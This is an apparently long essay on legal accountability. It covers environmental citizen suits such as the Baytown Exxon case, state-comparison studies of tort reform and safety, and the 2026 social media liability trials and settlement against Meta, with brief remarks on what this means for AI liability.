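ExxonMobil earned $33.7 billion in 2024, so the penalty was less than four hours of profit. The company said it spent at least $500 million on maintenance and related projects in each year of the violations, and the penalty was less than 3 percent of that annual amount. The groups' lawyers came mainly from the nonprofit National Environmental Law Center, while the 2021 judgment lists lawyers from six firms for Exxon. The groups could not have matched Exxon's legal spending for long without the prospect of recovering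 their fees, and they received none of the penalty.

It is hard to tell whether the suit made Baytown's air cleaner. Unauthorized emissions fell during the years at issue, which Hittner credited to Exxon's own efforts. He also refused to order any changes at the plant. The four projects came from an agreement between Exxon and the state regulator. The regulator may have acted partly because the groups had sued, but the timing alone cannot prove that.

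### Suits that force an agency to act

Citizens can affect a whole industry at once by suing the regulator. The Clean Air Act required the EPA to list air pollutants that endanger health and come from many sources, and then to set a national limit for each on a fixed schedule. By the mid-1970s the EPA agreed that lead met both conditions, but did not list it. The agency preferred to reduce the lead in gasoline and argued that it could choose whether to list a pollutant.

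The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an advocacy group, sued under section 304. In *NRDC v. Train* (1976), a federal appeals court held that the EPA had to list lead once it met the conditions for listing. The agency issued the first national limit on lead in outdoor air in 1978, at 1.5 micrograms per cubic meter. Lead levels then fell sharply, mostly because lead was being taken out of gasoline, which the EPA had already begun. The suit's contribution to the limit is therefore clearer than its contribution to the drop in lead levels.

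In a deadline suit, a court can order the agency to issue a rule but generally does not choose its content. NRDC could force the EPA to set a limit for lead, but not to set a strict one. Industry can still lobby the agency over the limit and challenge the finished rule in court. The suit still helps an outspent group because the agency can no longer avoid issuing a rule by doing nothing.

In *Environmental Citizen Suits and the Inequities of Races to the Top*, Adelman and Reilly-Diakun (2021) studied federal environmental litigation from 2001 to 2016, mostly with Justice Department data. Ordinary enforcement suits against polluters, like the one against Exxon, made up only about 18 percent of the litigation, and suits involving the government were far more common. Under the Clean Air Act, almost 90 percent of the cases in their Justice Department sample challenged rules, and companies brought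 some of these challenges.

### Counting the suits

Adelman and Reilly-Diakun also review earlier counts by the Environmental Law Institute, a research organization, and by Kristi Smith, James May and Mark Ryan. The studies cover different statutes and types of defendants, so their totals do not form a single trend.

| Count | Period | Citizen suits | Who sued, or how the suits ended |
|---|---|---|---|
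| Environmental Law Institute | 1978–1984 | 349 | National groups took part in 90% of the Clean Water Act suits |
| Smith | 1995–2000 | 287 | Small groups filed 60%, large ones 12%; 52% settled |
| May | 1995–2002 | About 70 a year | Companies, landowners, states and others filed 35% |
| Ryan | 2007–2016 | 567 (Clean Water Act, nonfederal defendants) | Nearly all settled through court-approved agreements |

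May also counted about 650 notices a year, roughly nine for each suit. Some companies probably complied or settled after receiving a notice, and some groups probably gave up, but the count does not show how many did either. If many companies complied, the number of suits greatly understates the law's effect.

A third of the suits in Smith's study were against public bodies. Clean Water Act suits often target city sewage systems, industrial sites whose stormwater carries pollutants into rivers, and developers who fill in wetlands.

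Governments bring many more cases than citizens do. Adelman and Reilly-Diakun compare 170 citizen suits over discharge permits with about 10,500 state and federal enforcement actions and conclude that citizens added only 1.6 percent to the government total. But the 170 appears to come from a sample of the suits they found. Scaled up to all 784 of their Clean Water Act suits, the figure would be about 540, or 5 percent, which fits better with Ryan's count. Even at 5 percent, citizen suits could only supplement government enforcement.

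Advocacy groups do fairly well when a judge decides. Issues in Science and Technology reports that they won about half of their cases in a set of 25,775 federal environmental cases from 1988 to 2022. The federal government won about 70 percent, and companies won just over a third of their suits against anyone other than another company. Adelman and Reilly-Diakun found that environmental groups won less often, with rates of 40 percent in the federal circuit that covers the West Coast, 44 percent in Washington, D.C., and 32 percent elsewhere, but still did better than other kinds of plaintiff. Rea notes that companies dominate lobbying on energy, so court seems to be a better venue for these groups than lobbying.

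A win in court does not show that pollution fell. Legal Planet's *Of sewage spills and citizen suits* (2016) tracks spill rates between 1996 and 2015 in California sewer systems that did and did not face citizen enforcement. Spill rates are more useful to advocates than court wins, but the comparison is hard to interpret because groups tend to sue the systems that spill most. Those systems might have improved anyway after an unusually bad year, or might have improved and still spilled more than the others. A study by Langpap and Shimshack of 54 cases against public sewage plants, cited by Adelman and Reilly-Diakun, also found evidence that citizen suits displace some official enforcement.

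### Whether groups choose the easy cases

Some critics think the fees encourage groups to sue over violations that are easy to prove instead of those that do the most harm. In 1990 the political scientist Michael Greve called the result an "environmentalist enforcement cartel". Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting in *Laidlaw*, complained of a "self-appointed mini-EPA" that is not accountable to voters. The law firm Allen Matkins explains that a group generally cannot direct settlement money for environmental projects to itself, so legal fees are the recognized way to pay for its work.

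Adelman and Reilly-Diakun reply that fees are too rare and too small to explain the suits. Environmental groups received them in only 17 percent of their cases, and the median award under the Clean Air Act fell from about $100,000 to $20,000 during the study period. But these figures come mostly from cases against the federal government. Greve was worried about settlements with private polluters, who often agree to pay the group's fees, and the Justice Department's records would generally miss those payments.

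Adelman and Reilly-Diakun also argue that the groups' high success rate counts against the charge that they choose easy cases, but the rate seems at least as consistent with the charge, since a group that sued only over easy violations would win most of the time. Smith's figures are better evidence against the claim of a cartel, because they show that small local groups were filing most of the suits by the late 1990s. Government officials also told the Environmental Law Institute in the 1980s that many notices concerned violations that deserved action but that the EPA had missed or not prioritized.

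The critics are probably right that groups prefer violations they can prove cheaply. The statutes make such cases attractive, and a small organization that spends its whole budget on one uncertain case may not survive to bring another. This preference is a smaller problem than the violations nobody sues over, because an easily proved violation is still illegal and may be as harmful as one that is hard to prove.

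California and Washington State accounted for about 40 percent of the suits against polluters in Adelman and Reilly-Diakun's sample, while heavily industrial Texas and Louisiana had few for their size. The number of environmental groups in a state best predicted how many environmental suits it had, and suits were no more common where official enforcement was weak. The researchers estimate that only about six suits a year nationwide concerned pollution in minority or otherwise disadvantaged communities. Congress wanted citizens to sue where officials failed to enforce the law, but citizens have mostly sued where public support for environmental protection was already strong. The Baytown suit is an exception, and it required two established organizations and a specialist legal center.

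### What a citizen suit depends on

Citizen suits are cheap to bring only when there is a numerical limit, the company must measure and report its own performance, and a statute lets outsiders sue. In the PFOA case, DuPont had no federal limit to break and did not have to publish its measurements, so Wilbur Tennant had to show that the chemical had harmed his cows. Similarly, if no rule limits how often a scooter's brake controller may fail and the maker keeps its test results private, a safety group has no limit to enforce before someone crashes.

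A clear duty does not always need a number to be enforceable. Nearly 40 percent of the suits that Adelman and Reilly-Diakun studied made procedural claims, such as that an agency had approved a project without properly studying its environmental effects. It is fairly easy to check whether an agency published a study or met a deadline. A duty to be "reasonably safe" is much harder to enforce because both sides need experts to argue about what is reasonable, as in a design-defect case.

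Only a legislature can create this combination of rules, so advocates still need to win there, but citizen suits let a victory last longer. In 2024, two advocacy groups could still enforce a right that Congress had granted in 1970, however reluctant officials were to use it. An AI safety group could similarly enforce a duty to publish test results by a fixed date, but only if the legislature that imposed the duty also gave outsiders the right to sue.

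## Statistical studies of whether liability makes people safer

The records of citizen suits show how often people sue and win, but not whether fewer people get hurt. To learn that, researchers must estimate how many injuries there would have been under a different law. They can do this by comparing American states, because each has its own tort law. Since the mid-1980s, many states have passed "tort reform" laws that make suing harder or less profitable, and they have done so in different years and in different ways.

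### How the comparisons work

Suppose a state limits damages for pain and suffering in 2003. Over the next five years, avoidable injuries in its hospitals rise from 100 to 104 per 10,000 patients. In states that did not change their laws, the rate falls from 90 to 85. If the first state's rate would also have fallen by five without the limit, it would now be 95, so a researcher attributes the nine additional injuries per 10,000 patients to the limit. Economists call this a difference-in-differences comparison. It accounts for lasting differences in safety between states and for changes that occurred in every state at once.

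The comparison fails if the state's injury rate was already following a different trend. If the rate had been rising for years before 2003, the limit may have caused none of the nine extra injuries. Researchers can adjust for each state's own trend, but the adjustment may also hide a real effect that builds slowly.

States also tend to pass several reforms together, which makes it hard to tell their effects apart. Currie and MacLeod (2006), in *First Do No Harm?*, found that about 60 percent of the births they studied in places with a cap on pain-and-suffering damages also fell under a second reform. The timing of reforms can also distort the results, because the usual method sometimes compares a state that reformed late with one that reformed early, even though the early state may still be changing because of its own reform. In *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?*, a review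 of more than 100 findings, Courtemanche and Garuccio (2026) warn that studies of medical liability rarely correct for this.

A reform may also reduce liability less than its text suggests. Sharkey (2005) studied malpractice verdicts from 22 states and found that caps on pain-and-suffering damages had no significant effect on total compensation. One possible reason is that lawyers put more effort into proving lost wages and medical costs, which the caps don't cover. But most malpractice payments come from settlements. *An Empirical Study of the Impact of Tort Reforms on Medical Malpractice* (Avraham 2007) used a federal database of more than 100,000 settlement payments and found that caps reduced the number and average size of payments. Caps probably do lower liability, but studies of them measure the effect of reducing liability somewhat, not of eliminating it.

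### Accidental deaths

The study that opponents of litigation cite most readily is Rubin and Shepherd's *Tort Reform and Accidental Deaths* (2007), which compared states' rates of accidental death, excluding road deaths, from 1981 to 2000. After adjusting for income, age, alcohol consumption and other factors, they estimated that tort reforms were associated with about 24,000 fewer deaths overall. They suggest that lower liability costs made medicines and safety equipment cheaper, kept more doctors in practice, and led potential victims to be more careful, but they could not tell from their data which of these explanations was right.

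Viscusi's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* cites this result as evidence that reducing liability improves safety. Public Citizen, an advocacy group that defends the right to sue, had dismissed an earlier version of the study behind it as junk science in *New Report Claiming Connection Between Cutting Legal Rights and Accidental Deaths* (2005). Given the group's position, its criticism proves little, but the study's own checks give good reason to doubt the result. The table compares the main estimates with those that adjust for each state's trend.

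| Reform | Change in death rate, main estimate | Change after adjusting for state trends |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on pain-and-suffering damages | −3.5% | −2.2% |
| Stricter proof for punitive damages | −2.6% | +0.9% |
| Limits on product liability | −3.8% | +0.1% |
| Limits on interest for the period before judgment | −4.9% | −1.7% |
| Deducting the victim's insurance payments from damages | +4.7% | +3.6% |
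| Letting jurors hear about those payments | +2.4% | −1.2% |

After the adjustment, the effect of limiting product liability disappears, and only one of the six estimates is still statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. That estimate is for deducting insurance payments, which is associated with more deaths. Another check, meant to account for the possibility that death rates influence which states pass reforms, implies that limiting interest cut accidental deaths by 58 percent, which isn't credible. Rubin and Shepherd nevertheless describe their results as robust.

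*Tort Reform and Motor Vehicle Deaths* (Rubin and Shepherd, 2006) reached a different total for road deaths, linking reforms to about 7,500 more over almost the same period. Requiring stricter proof for punitive damages was associated with more deaths on the road but fewer elsewhere, while deducting insurance payments from damages was associated with fewer deaths on the road but more elsewhere. It is hard to see why either reform would have opposite effects on and off the road, so chance or other differences between the states may explain part of both results.

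State comparisons are also a poor way to detect safer product design. A company that sells the same scooter in all 50 states will not redesign its brake because a state with 2 percent of its customers has changed its law. Even if liability had a large effect on design, these studies could miss it, because the design would change in every state or in none. The same problem affects Viscusi's own comparison of states that allow punitive damages with states that don't, which found no difference in chemical accidents, accidental deaths or several other risks.

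### Doctors and hospitals

Medicine is easier to study because doctors practise under one state's law and hospitals record what happens to patients. Currie and MacLeod examined births from 1989 to 2001 in states whose tort laws changed. Some laws changed because courts struck down reforms as unconstitutional, so those changes were unlikely to be a response to problems in maternity wards.

Caps on pain-and-suffering damages raised the rate of caesarean sections by about 5 percent and preventable complications by about 6 percent. Many people expect caps to reduce caesareans, because they think doctors perform unnecessary ones to protect themselves from suits. But a caesarean carries its own risks and paid doctors about twice as much as a normal delivery, so fear of a suit can also discourage them from performing one.

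Limiting joint and several liability had the opposite effect. Under that rule, a patient harmed by both a doctor and a hospital can collect all the damages from either one, even if that defendant was only 10 percent to blame. The reform that Currie and MacLeod studied allowed this only when the defendant was at least half to blame, so careless doctors could rely less on a hospital to pay for their mistakes. Caesareans fell by about 7 percent and preventable complications by 13 percent.

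Neither reform affected complications that a doctor can't prevent, such as a baby in the breech position. This supports the explanation that doctors changed how much care they took, since a general change in patients' health would probably have affected those complications too. The reforms also had no effect on the share of newborns in poor condition. Carvell, Currie and MacLeod (2012), in *Accidental Death and the Rule of Joint and Several Liability*, later found that accidental deaths of all kinds fell after states made the same type of reform, whereas Rubin and Shepherd had found no clear effect.

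Hospital injuries provide some of the strongest evidence that liability deters carelessness. *The deterrent effect of tort law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) linked damage caps to higher rates of preventable injury. According to Nora Freeman Engstrom's 2015 review of an earlier version, on the legal site Jotwell, Zabinski and Black compared Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas, which adopted caps between 2003 and 2005, with 26 states that did not. Avoidable injuries gradually rose by 10 to 15 percent in the states with caps, but deaths did not visibly increase.

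Engstrom found this surprising. Only about 2 percent of negligently injured patients sue, and an insurer usually pays when they win. Premiums rarely depend on a doctor's own record. Doctors may still care about their reputations, because hospitals can search a federal database that lists every malpractice payment made on a doctor's behalf. The injury figures come from billing records, which miss some injuries, and something else may also have changed in the five states.

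In a review funded by the Kentucky Hospital Association, whose members stand to gain from damage caps, Courtemanche and Garuccio conclude that caps do not generally harm patients and that they reduce unnecessary treatment. Most of the studies behind the conclusion about harm found no effect on deaths or on other outcomes such as birth injuries. This doesn't directly contradict Zabinski and Black, who found more injuries without more deaths. But the review also reports a result that is difficult to explain if liability deters harm. Active-duty patients cannot sue over treatment at American military hospitals, and Frakes and Gruber found that this immunity had no detectable effect on the health outcomes of births there.

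The size of damages may matter less than what the law requires. Frakes and Jena (2014), in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, also looked at states that changed the standard of care for doctors. As Courtemanche and Garuccio report, raising the standard reduced preventable complications in areas where care had been poor and had no detectable effect where it was already good. A higher standard requires doctors who were following accepted local practice to change what they do, while a cap limits the damages they may owe for carelessness.

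### Pilots and drivers

Accidents often depend on the user as well as the manufacturer. Liability can make manufacturers more careful, but users who expect compensation if they are injured may take less care. Economists call this moral hazard.

Small aircraft provided an unusually clean test of how liability affects safety. In 1994 Congress barred most suits against manufacturers over small planes more than 18 years old. About 70 percent of the fleet was already that old, and the law applied to the rest as they passed that age. Manufacturers had built these planes long before, so the law could not change their design, and any change in accidents had to come mainly from owners and pilots.

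Helland and Tabarrok (2012) found in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* that planes had fewer accidents once their owners could no longer sue the manufacturer. In a 2008 draft, they estimated the drop at about 11 percent, or roughly 150 accidents and 58 deaths a year. Tabarrok's 2013 Marginal Revolution post, *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard*, gives the published figure as 13.6 percent. The effect vanished when they repeated the analysis as if Congress had passed the law limiting these suits in 1987, which suggests that planes do not simply become safer when they are 18 years old.

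Owners retired more old planes and flew much less at night. Pilots also wore seat belts and filed flight plans more often. Part of the drop therefore came from less flying rather than safer flying. The pilots' response is still surprising, since fear of dying in a crash should already have made them careful.

The study did not test whether liability makes manufacturers build safer planes, because it deliberately held design constant. A company deciding how to build a new plane still faced 18 years of possible suits. Manufacturers also resumed production after the law passed, which may have given pilots newer and safer planes to buy.

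The evidence on drivers is less consistent. Several places have adopted no-fault insurance, under which a driver's own insurer pays for injuries and the right to sue is limited or abolished. If liability makes drivers more careful, crashes should rise after the switch. Engstrom reports that some studies of New Zealand and Quebec, which ended such suits altogether, found marked increases in deaths, while other studies, using American data, found no effect.

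The studies probably disagree partly because who can prevent the accident differs from one study to the next. Suppose the law lets people hit by a drunk driver sue the bar that kept serving the driver. The bartender can see that a customer is drunk and can stop serving, while the people in the other car can do very little.

Liability is most likely to reduce injuries when the defendant can still prevent them cheaply and the victim can't. When the user controls most of the remaining risk, as with an old plane, removing liability can reduce accidents. A total that combines falls, poisonings, drownings and surgical errors mixes both situations, so whether liability appears to raise or lower it depends on which situation is more common. Even after allowing for this, researchers have not settled the question, and van Rooij and Brownlee (2021) call the evidence inconclusive in *Does Tort Deter?*.

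### New products

In the early 1990s, Viscusi and Michael Moore used data on large American manufacturers to test an argument companies often make, that liability discourages innovation, including innovation that would make products safer. They found that companies spent more on research and development as liability costs rose from low to moderate levels, and less only when those costs were very high relative to sales. Rose-Ackerman notes in *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts* (1994) that the high-cost group included the asbestos products and fireworks industries. Viscusi concedes that it is hard to separate cause from effect, since companies that invent more may also attract more suits.

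Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo have since used changes in the law to study cause and effect. In an early study, they found that states that limited doctors' liability had 14 percent fewer medical-device patents, according to *Does Tort Reform Actually Stifle Medtech Innovation?* (Crotti, 2016). Doctors who worry less about being sued may be less interested in buying safer devices.

Suits against suppliers had a very different effect. In 1990 Vitek, a leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt after its products failed. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied a material for the implants and could afford to pay. Other large suppliers saw that they could face similar suits over any implant, and many stopped selling to implant companies. A supplier that makes $100,000 a year from selling them plastic has little reason to risk $10 million in legal costs.

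*When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) found that patents for implants fell by 36 percent compared with other medical devices. That figure excludes jaw and breast implants, the products that had led to the original suits. Patents by foreign companies, which could more easily buy materials elsewhere, fell less. Congress protected the materials suppliers in 1998, and patenting recovered four to five years later. Galasso and Luo put the cost of the lost devices at $4.1 billion a year or more, without subtracting any harm those devices might have done.

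Galasso and Luo's most recent study, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (2024, published in a journal in 2026), comes closest to testing what a campaigner would want to know, because it follows companies after they are sued. It matched major suits against 45 medical-device companies with the companies' applications to sell new products from 1995 to 2020. While a suit was active, about seven years on average, the defendant was about 40 percent less likely to apply in the same product category. Rivals' applications in that category also fell somewhat. Applications in other categories did not fall, and those in the affected category recovered soon after the litigation ended.

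One reason for the delay is that plaintiffs may be able to use a redesign as evidence that the old product was defective. Lawyers therefore advise companies to be cautious about changing a product during a suit, which can postpone the improvement an advocate wants. However, devices introduced during and after the suits had fewer reports of deaths and serious injuries than earlier ones, and companies filed more safety-related patents. Companies may have redesigned their products or held back the riskiest ones. Either would reduce injuries from new devices, though some patients might lose a treatment they needed.

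Federal regulation affected how often people sued. For 20 years the Food and Drug Administration kept some injury reports in an undisclosed database, and Galasso and Luo found that the availability of public reports significantly affected how likely people were to sue. In 2008 the Supreme Court ruled that federal law generally preempts, or displaces, state-law claims over devices that received the agency's strictest form of approval. The number of suits over those devices then fell.

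### How far the results apply to software and disasters

None of these studies measured software, for which liability could work better or worse. An aircraft manufacturer could do little about a plane it had sold 18 years earlier, but a software company can often update every copy in a day, so it has more opportunity to respond to liability for old products. Users of a chatbot have less control over its replies than pilots have over whether to fly at night, so moral hazard is probably a weaker objection. But a seven-year suit could last through several generations of an AI model. A 40 percent drop in new products might please a campaigner who wants AI companies to slow down, but not one who wants them to release a safer version quickly.

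The implant study may be the closest parallel for companies that supply AI models to other businesses. Galasso and Luo name AI and robotics as fields where large suppliers might avoid risky customers, especially small companies that would go bankrupt if their products hurt people. An AI developer could refuse to supply a medical start-up, much as the plastics companies stopped supplying implant makers. But DuPont could give up its implant customers at little cost, whereas an AI developer can't abandon its main product so easily.

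The evidence is weakest for rare, very large losses, because these methods need many accidents. Small planes had 1,778 accidents in 1993 alone, but when Helland and Tabarrok compared only 17-year-old and 19-year-old planes, they found a drop of about 15 percent that was not statistically significant. Researchers have almost nothing to compare when a disaster happens once in several decades or has never happened.

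Results for ordinary accidents may not apply to catastrophes either, because a catastrophe could leave a company unable to pay the damages it owes. Rose-Ackerman prefers regulation in that situation, but prefers lawsuits for very unlikely events, which would be expensive to regulate one by one. An AI catastrophe could be both very unlikely and too large for the company to pay for, and studies of surgery, aircraft and implants can't show which condition should count for more.

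## The social media trials of 2026

None of those studies covered software, but juries have since heard liability cases about digital products that billions of people use. In March 2026 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, lost two trials over harm to children, and in August it agreed to change both apps to settle with most of the states. Social media companies had avoided such trials for years with the help of a federal law that doesn't protect carmakers or cigarette makers.

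### How plaintiffs got around section 230

Congress passed section 230 of the Communications Decency Act in 1996. It bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post. If someone posts a lie about a neighbor on Facebook, the neighbor can sue the author but not Meta. Judges applied the law broadly and often dismissed suits over harmful posts before discovery, so few plaintiffs saw the companies' files.

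*Lemmon v. Snap* (2021) showed a way around section 230. Three young men died in Wisconsin in 2017 when their car hit a tree after reaching 123 miles per hour. One had just opened Snapchat, which had a filter showing the user's speed, and many users believed the app would reward them for going over 100. The parents of two of the men sued Snap, the app's maker, for negligent design. The trial judge dismissed the case under section 230, but a federal appeals court reversed. Snap could have removed the filter without checking or changing anything its users posted, so the suit treated Snap as the maker of a product rather than a publisher.

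Other families' lawyers then used this reasoning against features that nearly every user encounters, such as endless scrolling, autoplay and beauty filters. Two judges handled most of their cases and allowed different claims. In Los Angeles, Judge Carolyn Kuhl ruled in 2023 that social media platforms are not "products" under product liability law, but that users could sue the companies for negligence. In the federal cases, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who later heard Musk's suit against OpenAI, assessed each feature separately. She allowed claims over weak age checks and parental controls, but dismissed claims over endless feeds because she thought they concerned publishing other people's posts.

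In August 2026 a federal appeals court refused Meta's request to step in before trial because section 230 can be a defense to liability but is not immunity from being sued (Law360, *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*). Immunity would allow an immediate appeal, but a company with only a defense may have to go through discovery and a trial first. More than 3,000 federal suits could therefore continue (The Straits Times, *US court rules Meta, other tech firms must face thousands of lawsuits*, 2026).

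The design argument could still fail on appeal. Endless scrolling can harm users only if they want to see the next post, so a claim about the scrolling may really be a claim about the posts. Some of the companies' critics are also uneasy about the argument. Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026) calls Meta a terrible company but objects to the verdicts.

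### The K.G.M. verdict

A 20-year-old Californian brought the first of the Los Angeles bellwether cases to reach a jury. Court papers call her K.G.M., and her lawyers called her Kaley. She started using YouTube, which Google owns, at 6 and Instagram at 11, two years below Instagram's minimum age. She testified that she developed depression and a distorted view of her body as she compared herself with others online.

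Kaley's lawyers relied heavily on Meta's own documents. Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) describes one in which the company wrote that it had to "bring them in as tweens" to win with teenagers. Another showed that 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep returning to Instagram as to competing apps. The companies answered that Kaley's medical records indicated abuse at home and that her therapist had never recorded social media as a cause of her problems.

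The jury only had to find that her compulsive use was a "substantial factor" in her illness, which could be true even if her home life did more damage. The verdict is therefore weak evidence about what Instagram does to teenagers in general. Meta still maintains that teen mental health "cannot be linked to a single app", according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026).

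On March 25, 2026, after a five-week trial and nine days of deliberation, the jurors found both companies negligent. They awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. Meta owed 70 percent of the total, or $4.2 million, and YouTube owed $1.8 million. Kuhl's court refused to overturn the verdict in June (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and Meta appealed in July.

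By early November no second Los Angeles case had reached a verdict. According to Constantin's *Meta avoids second social media addiction trial as teenage plaintiff drops case* (2026), a Florida teenager dropped his case against Meta in July, days before trial. YouTube, TikTok and Snap had already settled with him. Two more teenagers were due to go to trial together in the fall, but Meta, TikTok and YouTube settled with them, and Snap settled during jury selection. The terms are confidential, according to Claims Journal's *Snap Finalizing Settlement to Avoid LA Trial on Addiction Claims* (2026).

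This is how Galanter expected repeat players to behave. It also leaves outsiders with only one verdict for estimating what the other cases are worth. If Meta had to pay $4.2 million in each of 3,000 suits, it would owe $12.6 billion, but the cases differ so much that the real figure could be far lower or higher.

### New Mexico's two cases

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta under a 1970 state consumer protection law. On March 24, the day before the K.G.M. verdict, a Santa Fe jury found that Meta had misled the public about its apps' safety for children, including the risk from sexual predators. The jury counted 75,000 violations and set a penalty of $5,000 for each, or $375 million in total. As in a citizen suit over a discharge permit, the state could collect for each violation without proving that the company had made any particular person ill.

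On August 6, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled that Meta had also created a public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the public. He ordered it to pay another $567 million, of which $420 million would go to treatment for young people. Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026) reports that he also ordered Meta to limit the hours that people under 17 spend on its apps, improve its age checks, handle reports of child sexual abuse better and restrict how its chatbots talk to children. Meta said it would appeal, and it can ask to delay payment until the appeal is over.

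In October, New Mexico won a much larger penalty in a separate case. PBS News' *Meta must pay New Mexico $25 billion, its biggest fine ever* (2026) reports that Meta was penalized for deceiving Facebook users about their privacy. The case shows how much one state can win from a technology company under existing law, but it adds no evidence on design claims.

### The settlement with 47 states

Twenty-nine states sued Meta in federal court in 2023, and others sued in their own courts. The first four states went to trial in Oakland in August 2026, seeking roughly $200 billion in penalties. On August 26, in the second week of the trial, Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and several territories. New Mexico and Florida did not join, and Texas settled separately.

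Meta will pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years, and $17.1 billion if its rivals accept similar rules, according to Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion*. Some of the money settles older claims about privacy, at least in Massachusetts. Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *AG Campbell Reaches Landmark Settlement With Meta That Requires Design Changes* (2026) lists most of the changes for users aged 13 to 17:

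- By default, they can use Facebook and Instagram for a combined two hours a day and cannot use them between midnight and 6 a.m., except for messaging.
- The apps send no notifications overnight or during school hours.
- Teenagers no longer see how many likes their own posts receive, and they cannot use filters that imitate cosmetic surgery.
- They can turn off autoplay and the personalized feed.
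- Their accounts are private by default, and adults they haven't connected with cannot message them.

Meta must also estimate the age of every user in the participating states, remove children under 13 and pay for an independent auditor for five years. Parents who link their accounts to a teenager's can loosen many of the limits.

Congress had considered two bills on the same subject. The Senate's version of the Kids Online Safety Act would make platforms take reasonable care to design features that prevent harms such as eating disorders and compulsive use. It passed the Senate 91 to 3 in 2024, but the House never voted on it. The App Store Accountability Act would make app stores check users' ages and get a parent's consent before a child downloads an app. Both bills got through committee in March 2026 and then stalled again, according to Gioino (2026), in *Meta’s $18 billion settlement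 leaves out the child protections*.

The settlement is stricter than the Senate bill in some ways, because it includes a daily limit and an overnight block and the bill does not. But the settlement binds one company for ten years, while a statute would also cover TikTok, YouTube and future companies. A general duty of care, unlike a list of banned features, could also apply to harmful features that haven't been invented yet.

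### What the sums mean to Meta

Meta made about $60 billion in profit on about $200 billion in revenue in 2025. The table shows how long Meta would take to earn each sum in profit at that rate.

| Outcome | Amount Meta owes | Time to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| K.G.M. verdict | $4.2 million | 37 minutes |
| New Mexico child-safety case | $942 million | 6 days |
| Settlement, guaranteed part | $1.21 billion a year for ten years | 7 days in each year |
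| Settlement, maximum | $1.71 billion a year for ten years | 10 days in each year |
| New Mexico privacy case | $25 billion | 5 months |

The August ruling in New Mexico did not alarm investors. Meta's shares opened about half a percent lower the next day and regained most of the loss. At its maximum, the settlement costs Meta less than 1 percent of its revenue each year and about 1 percent of its market value in total. The founder of Mothers Against Media Addiction, an advocacy group, told Gioino that the amount disappointed her.

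Even damages that are a small share of profit can change a company's behavior if they exceed the cost of making the product safer. For Meta, that cost is mostly the advertising revenue it gives up when teenagers spend less time on its apps, and nobody outside the company knows how much that is. The two-hour limit could cost Meta more than the payments do, particularly if teenagers move to TikTok when their time runs out.

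The terms suggest that Meta worries about this. In *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General Over Alleged Harms*, an analysis for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, Calvert (2026) explains that Meta pays the last $5 billion or so only if Google and TikTok each contribute a similar amount and adopt daily limits, night blocks and better age checks. Meta would then pay more, but its main competitors would be under the same restrictions.

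### Who brought the changes about

In 2021 the whistleblower Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave journalists and Congress internal research that included findings on Instagram and teenage girls. Later that year, state attorneys general opened a joint investigation of Instagram, and Matthew Bergman, who had spent much of his career suing asbestos companies, founded the Social Media Victims Law Center, a small firm that represents families. Former employees later testified in the K.G.M. trial.

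Bereaved parents were the public face of the campaign and brought some of its cases, including *Lemmon*. LegalReader's *California Jury Finds Meta, YouTube Liable for Social Media Addiction* (2026) reports that the consolidated claims include more than 350 families and about 250 school districts. Their suits also helped make internal documents public. A court unsealed a batch in November 2025, and Tech Oversight Project's *Meta’s Unsealed Internal Documents Prove Years of Deliberate Harm and Inaction* (2025) used it to argue against federal limits on state child-safety laws.

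Some of the lawyers worked for larger firms. Mark Lanier, who tried the K.G.M. case, was already one of the country's best-known trial lawyers, and John Morgan, who represented one of the teenagers in the fall, runs one of the country's largest injury firms. Lawyers like these can pay for a long trial with fees from earlier cases. States also hired private lawyers, and the plaintiffs' firm Edelson represented five of the jurisdictions that settled (Edelson, 2026).

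State power seems to account for most of the product changes. The private suits produced one $6 million verdict and a series of confidential payments, but no public commitment to redesign an app. The states could threaten Meta with $200 billion and ask a judge to order changes, and they didn't have to prove what had made each child ill. They would probably have won something without the K.G.M. case, since they had begun investigating years before that trial and New Mexico won its verdict a day before Kaley won hers.

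They might have won less without the people who acted earlier. Haugen's documents helped prompt the investigation, and the *Lemmon* parents established an argument that later plaintiffs used against section 230. No one can say how much each contributed, because families and states were suing at the same time and, in federal court, before the same judge. But an outspent group that hopes to repeat the result will probably need an attorney general. Officials are more likely to act on harm to children, which worries voters in both parties, than on a risk that few voters have noticed.

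### The school districts' defeat in California

Hundreds of school districts also sued, mainly to recover what they had spent on students' mental health. In June 2024 Kuhl rejected four districts' claims. She reasoned that the districts do not suffer from social media addiction themselves and that it does not physically injure them (Insurance Journal, 2024). In *Court Dismisses School Districts' Lawsuits Over Social Media "Addiction"*, the law professor Eric Goldman (2024) criticizes the districts and argues that by suing, they had to admit that they were failing to support their own students.

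In November 2026, a California appeals court agreed with Kuhl that the four districts, from California, Florida, Washington and Rhode Island, cannot sue for negligence or nuisance, according to Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*. In federal court, Gonzalez Rogers had let other districts pursue a nuisance claim, as Bloomberg Government's *Tech Giants Denied Prompt Appeal in Schools’ Addiction Suit* (2025) reports, and Meta settled with one of them, in Breathitt County, Kentucky, in May 2026. A district's chances therefore depend heavily on which court hears its case.

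The defeat matters to advocates because a group that spends its budget responding to a harm is in a position more like a school district's than Kaley's.

### Objections to the settlement

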